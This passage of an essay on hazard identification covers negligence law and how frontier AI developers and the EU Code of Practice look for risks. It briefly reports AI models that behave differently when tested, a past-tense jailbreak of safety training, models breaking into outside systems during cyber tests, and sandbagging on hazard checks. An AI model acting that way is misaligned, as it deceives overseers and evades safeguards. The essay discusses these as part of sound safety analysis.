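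One remedy is to agree on a number of days in advance and pay the inspector the same whatever she concludes. Another is to require her to make each objection specific, so that she can't delay a project forever over an unspecified doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues let a reviewer begin with something as vague as "I think there's something missing here", but somebody must later dismiss the doubt or turn it into a definite claim.

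The second remedy has a drawback, because an inspector can have good reason to think a list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. For example, the team may have found only three of the ten hazards she planted. Ignoring this evidence until she named a real omission would repeat the *Columbia* managers' mistake. She should be able to object to a poor search as well as to a missing hazard.

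### When a search is adequate in law

Baybutt writes that after an accident, lawyers may argue that a company was negligent because its hazard analysis did not identify what happened. He thinks it is unfair to criticise a team without evidence that it worked badly, and compares this to blaming a doctor whose patient dies despite responsible care. His firm sells help with hazard studies, so he has an interest in the matter, but courts take a broadly similar view of negligence. They generally ask what was reasonably foreseeable at the time and weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the cost of preventing it.

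A court can therefore decide that a search was adequate without deciding that it was complete. It can check whether the team used a recognised method, consulted the right people and read the available warnings. Baybutt points out that one published guide has a 46-page checklist, which no team could apply to every part of a plant. A reasonable team may skip most of it, even though one of the skipped questions might have revealed the hazard.

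The English case of *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) shows how a hospital can meet this standard and still miss the hazard that injures its patients. In 1947 two men were left paralysed from the waist down after minor operations on the same day. The hospital had stored glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and the court accepted that some had seeped in through invisible cracks. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, because the danger was not generally known in 1947. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital that continued the practice once the danger was known could be found negligent.

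Officials in the Australian insulation programme, by contrast, had been warned of the danger, so they could hardly say later that nobody could have foreseen it. At a meeting in February 2009, before the deaths in the programme, industry representatives told them about deaths in New Zealand involving the same kind of foil. The officials did not ask for more information.

Courts don't usually require people to have foreseen the exact sequence of events, as long as the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A hospital might therefore be liable for a loss of oxygen pressure even if the cause was unusual. Hindsight makes this hard to judge fairly, because almost any accident looks foreseeable if someone describes the kind of harm broadly enough.

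An outside check can also change what counts as foreseeable. Once the inspector has written "the tank could contain the wrong gas" in her report, the hospital can no longer claim that nobody had thought of it. This gives managers a reason to act on her doubts, but may also tempt them to keep her from writing them down.

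## Risk identification for frontier AI models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the leading chatbots and coding assistants. Their developers also have to list what could go wrong and decide when to stop looking, but they lack three advantages the hospital team had. An oxygen supply has one job, its parts don't gain new abilities after installation, and other hospitals have run similar systems for decades.

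### A product with no fixed job

A HAZOP team starts by writing down what each section of pipe should do, but nobody can do the same for a model that summarises contracts in one office and writes software in another. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) points out that the use determines which risks matter. If a model sometimes invents facts, that is a serious problem in a summary of a legal contract but a minor one in a summary of a film review.

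Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, goes further and calls the evaluation of such models "intractable" unless someone defines the conditions in which they will operate. As a remedy, she borrows the *operational design domain* from self-driving cars. It describes the conditions a system is built for, so analysts can ask what could go wrong within those conditions and how the system might end up outside them.

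Defining a narrow domain would help a hospital that buys a model to draft discharge letters. It would help the developer much less, because the developer sells the same model to customers whose uses it doesn't choose. The developer's list of risks might be complete for the domain it defined while customers used the model for everything else.

Piorkowski and colleagues suggest that the people who know the model, its training data, its instructions and its use each identify the risks of their own part. The results for the model could then be reused whenever someone found a new use for it. This saves effort, but it can miss hazards that come from a combination of parts. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once a customer connects it to a company's email.

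### Few accidents and late discoveries

Developers have little accident history to learn from. Ziosi and colleagues note that databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the incidents that attracted the most attention instead of the most likely or most serious ones. A developer therefore can't use these incidents as a random sample to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind.

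A model's abilities can also become apparent only after its release, because testers may give it less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its users will later have. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that can do this may behave differently when it is being tested.

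Small changes to a model or a prompt can also cause failures that tests miss. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Other researchers got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A tester could have tried thousands of requests in the present tense without discovering this weakness.

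### Catalogues of AI risks

Several groups have published taxonomies that sort AI risks into categories, some with ten entries and others with thousands. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, who recommend taxonomies as a way to reduce blind spots and give people a shared picture of the risks. But Koessler and Schuett warn that, without empirical data, a taxonomy may give a misleading sense of completeness.

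Like the car fault tree, a taxonomy can draw attention away from whatever it leaves out, and AI developers have no equivalent of breakdown records to correct the mistake. A developer would probably do better to write its own list first and then check it against a taxonomy.

The choice of categories also affects where people look for risks. Ziosi and colleagues write that regulators distinguish a model's *capabilities* (what it can do), its *propensities* (what it tends to do), its *affordances* (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) and other sources of risk, such as how someone has configured it. They find that companies concentrate on capabilities and propensities, and examine affordances and the setting a model runs in less systematically.

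In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Most published risk frameworks covered cyberattacks, and OpenAI's also included the risk that a model might undermine its safeguards. But these entries describe what a model might do and don't prompt anyone to ask what it could reach from the test computer. Given the pattern that Ziosi and colleagues found, most published frameworks probably didn't list the test setting as a source of risk, although the companies may have considered it internally.

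### What twelve developers promised to look for

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks describing how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% on one it addressed moderately well and 100% on one it addressed in an exemplary way.

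The median score for risk identification across the twelve frameworks was 16%. Cohere, Microsoft and Naver scored lowest, at 7%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 32%. A framework that combined the best passages from all twelve would have scored 47%.

The criteria covered known risks, unknown risks and how risks could lead to harm. Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four broad kinds of known risk, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. Most didn't explain why they had left others out. Cohere did, saying that it excluded nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because research on their likelihood was still immature. This treats ignorance about a hazard as a reason to leave it off the list. The criteria that OpenAI and Meta published for including a risk have a similar weakness, since they favour measurable risks and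 a newly suspected hazard may not be measurable.

Nearly every company scored 0% for finding new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned testing for "emerging risks". None of them described a process designed to find kinds of risk that nobody had listed.

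METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A company can set a threshold only for an ability it has already thought of measuring, so a gap in risk identification limits the rest of its framework.

The frameworks' agreement on a few kinds of risk is weak evidence that those are the ones that matter, because companies that borrow from each other are not searching for risks independently. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

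### Promises, practice and newer grades

Stelling and colleagues scored published commitments, so their results don't show what the companies found internally. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, for example, but the assessment counted only what was in the company's framework. Companies may also fail to keep their commitments. After committing to share evaluation results, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the document that usually contains them. Even a perfect score would show only that a company had promised to search for risks, since the criteria don't measure how good the search is.

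The assessors worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework, and one of them had led the earlier work that the criteria came from. They published their reasons for each score, so others can check them.

Laws can make companies more likely to keep such promises, but may also lead them to promise less. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but this penalty doesn't cover a failure to look for new kinds of risk if the developer never promised to look for them.

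Companies have revised their frameworks since the assessment. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main reason was that the level of risk depends on every developer, and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down. This explains a change in how Anthropic responds to risks, but doesn't suggest that it has become better at finding them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits five leading developers with fuller frameworks but says they have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds or independent audits.

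The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, also grades companies on risk assessment, which includes how they test their models. The table compares its grades in the *AI Safety Index* (2025, 2026) with the earlier scores for risk identification.

| Developer | Risk identification, Stelling and colleagues | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
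| OpenAI | 32% | B | C+ |
| Anthropic | 26% | B | C+ |
| Meta | 23% | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | C+ | C+ |
| xAI | 22% | D | D− |

The lower grades for OpenAI and Anthropic don't prove that their searches got worse, because the graders may have become stricter and the institute changed part of its index between the two editions. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind for its published commitments but lower in both sets of grades, so a company's ranking depends on what the assessors count.

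### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose *systemic* risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria.

The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must also compile its own list of other possible systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, using what it knows about its model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. It then analyses the nature and sources of these risks, decides which its model poses, and writes scenarios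 showing how each could lead to harm.

The duty to compile a further list partly fills the gap that Stelling and colleagues found. But the Code has no stopping rule. It doesn't set a minimum number of analysts or sessions, or require a certain period without new risks being found, and the number of scenarios only has to be "appropriate". If a company reports that it looked beyond the four named risks and found nothing, the AI Office has to judge how thorough the search was.

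Under the Code, however, companies may have to reopen a search. A signatory must update its assessment if it has reason to believe that its earlier justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or when the model gains access to new tools. This requirement is sensible because a model's abilities may become apparent late, but it doesn't specify how much a company should search before release.

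### Seven ways to look for risks

Bengio and colleagues list seven practices for identifying AI risks. These practices draw new ideas from different sources, so they are likely to miss different risks.

| Practice | Where new entries come from | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomy | Categories of known risks | Risks nobody has catalogued |
| Threat modelling | The steps by which a threat could cause harm | Threats nobody chose to model |
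| Fishbone diagram | Working backwards from a harm to its causes | Harms nobody started from |
| Scenario planning | Stories about plausible futures | Futures that seem implausible |
| Forecasting | Trends in past and present data | Sudden breaks in a trend |
| Expert consultation | Specialists, users and affected people | Whatever the invited people don't know |
| Bug bounty | Outsiders paid to report faults | Problems that don't qualify for payment |

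None of these practices comes with a rule for when to stop. Bug bounties have the advantage that several people may report the same fault, which allows a capture–recapture estimate of the total number of faults, though faults that are easy to find would probably make the estimate too low.

Bengio and colleagues class red-teaming as risk analysis, while Stelling and colleagues treat its open-ended form as a way to find unknown risks. Red-teaming results vary with who takes part, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. A developer that reports finding no new risks should also report these details. As Bengio and colleagues warn, failing to find a risk doesn't show that the risk is low.

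### Language models as hazard analysts

Developers and safety engineers can also ask language models to suggest hazards. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects results from earlier studies. In one study, 64% of the responses contained useful information. In another, which used four leading models to try to automate HAZOP, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. In a third, about half of the unsafe instructions that ChatGPT-4 suggested for an STPA study needed expert correction. Newer models may do better, but all these figures measure how much of the output was good and provide little information about what the models left out.

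Ordinary software can prevent some omissions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that creates an empty slot for each of the four ways an instruction can be unsafe, then has a language model fill the slots, so the model can't skip one without anyone noticing. But, as in any STPA study, the analysis leaves out any instruction missing from the diagram.

Another approach is to base a model's suggestions on past events. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents HaGen, a program that generates hazard scenarios from incident reports collected by NASA. An analyst can ask it for a scenario in which an airliner is damaged on its final approach in clear weather, and review the evidence it provides. This suits aviation, which has a large archive of incident reports, but frontier AI has no comparable archive.

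*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) compared the risks of companion chatbots identified by people and by language models. In eight workshops, 45 AI practitioners listed 244 risks, starting from a blank page. The researchers then had language models suggest risks for the same product. In one version, the models played roles such as a parent, a product manager and a pharmacist and passed ideas to each other. Only 108 of the practitioners' risks, or 44%, matched at least one risk from the models.

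The models therefore missed more than half of what the practitioners found. The 44% figure doesn't measure how many valid risks the practitioners missed, which matters just as much to someone who wants to use models to fill gaps.

Zhou and colleagues report that the risks produced by their network of role-playing models were about 1.1 points more novel, on a five-point scale, than those from a single model. But they scored only the risks that matched ones from the workshops, so a risk that no practitioner had thought of couldn't improve the network's score. One of its highest-rated ideas, that users might become too dependent on the chatbot, had appeared in earlier research.

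### Does a model's list help or narrow the search?

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave lists of risks to 11 teams of young chatbot users and asked them to work out further consequences. Five teams started with risks from the practitioners and listed an average of 15.6 consequences. The other six started with the same number of risks from the models and listed an average of 21.1. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from later effects. The result is encouraging, but it comes from very few teams, and a longer list doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of consequences.

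The experiment also can't show whether either list narrowed the teams' thinking, because no team started without one. Siddique argues that a draft written by a model can narrow a safety engineer's thinking in four ways. The engineer adopts the draft's categories, spends most of her time checking its entries, and doubts any hazard she finds that is missing from the draft. Her managers may also give her less time because the draft took only minutes to produce.

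In Siddique's theory, these effects multiply. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 60% of the hazards, and a model finds 40%. If each of the four effects leaves her with 80% of her remaining ability, she will find only about 25% of the hazards missing from the model's draft. Together they will find about 55%, less than she would have found alone. If they had worked separately, with no loss of time and no tendency to miss the same hazards, they would have found 76%.

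Siddique has not tested this on engineers, and the four 80% figures are only an illustration. Still, the engineer should write her own list before seeing the model's, and then ask the model what she has missed. This takes little effort and is consistent with the experiments on sample objectives.

### Several models, or one searcher several times

Asking several models can help a developer find more hazards, but it helps less if the models tend to miss the same ones, as analysts with the same training do. Three models that each found 70% of the hazards would together miss only 2.7% if their misses were independent, but up to 30% if their misses overlapped.

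Different models may well share such gaps. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that separately developed models process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities, though this is only indirect evidence about hazard lists. There is even less reason to expect independence when copies of one model play different roles, as in Zhou and colleagues' network. Asking a model to think like a parent and then like a pharmacist may bring up different ideas, but both answers depend on what the same model has learned.

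A developer could measure how much a second model adds by planting 100 hazards in a set of documents and giving the documents to both models. If each model misses 30 hazards and their misses are independent, about nine hazards will be missed by both. If 25 are missed by both, the second model has found only five of the 30 that the first one missed, and adds little.

The developer could use a similar test before trusting a model to judge whether a list is complete. A model will nearly always suggest ten more hazards if asked, so new suggestions alone don't show that anything important was missing. The developer can instead remove important entries from finished lists and check whether the model identifies them. The test should avoid famous accidents, which may be in the model's training data.

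A frontier developer has a further problem if it asks a model to check a list of that model's own hazards. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models performed worse in evaluations than in other settings, a pattern called *sandbagging*. A model that did this during the check could leave out the most important hazards, so the developer also needs people or other systems to search for hazards without relying on that model's answers.
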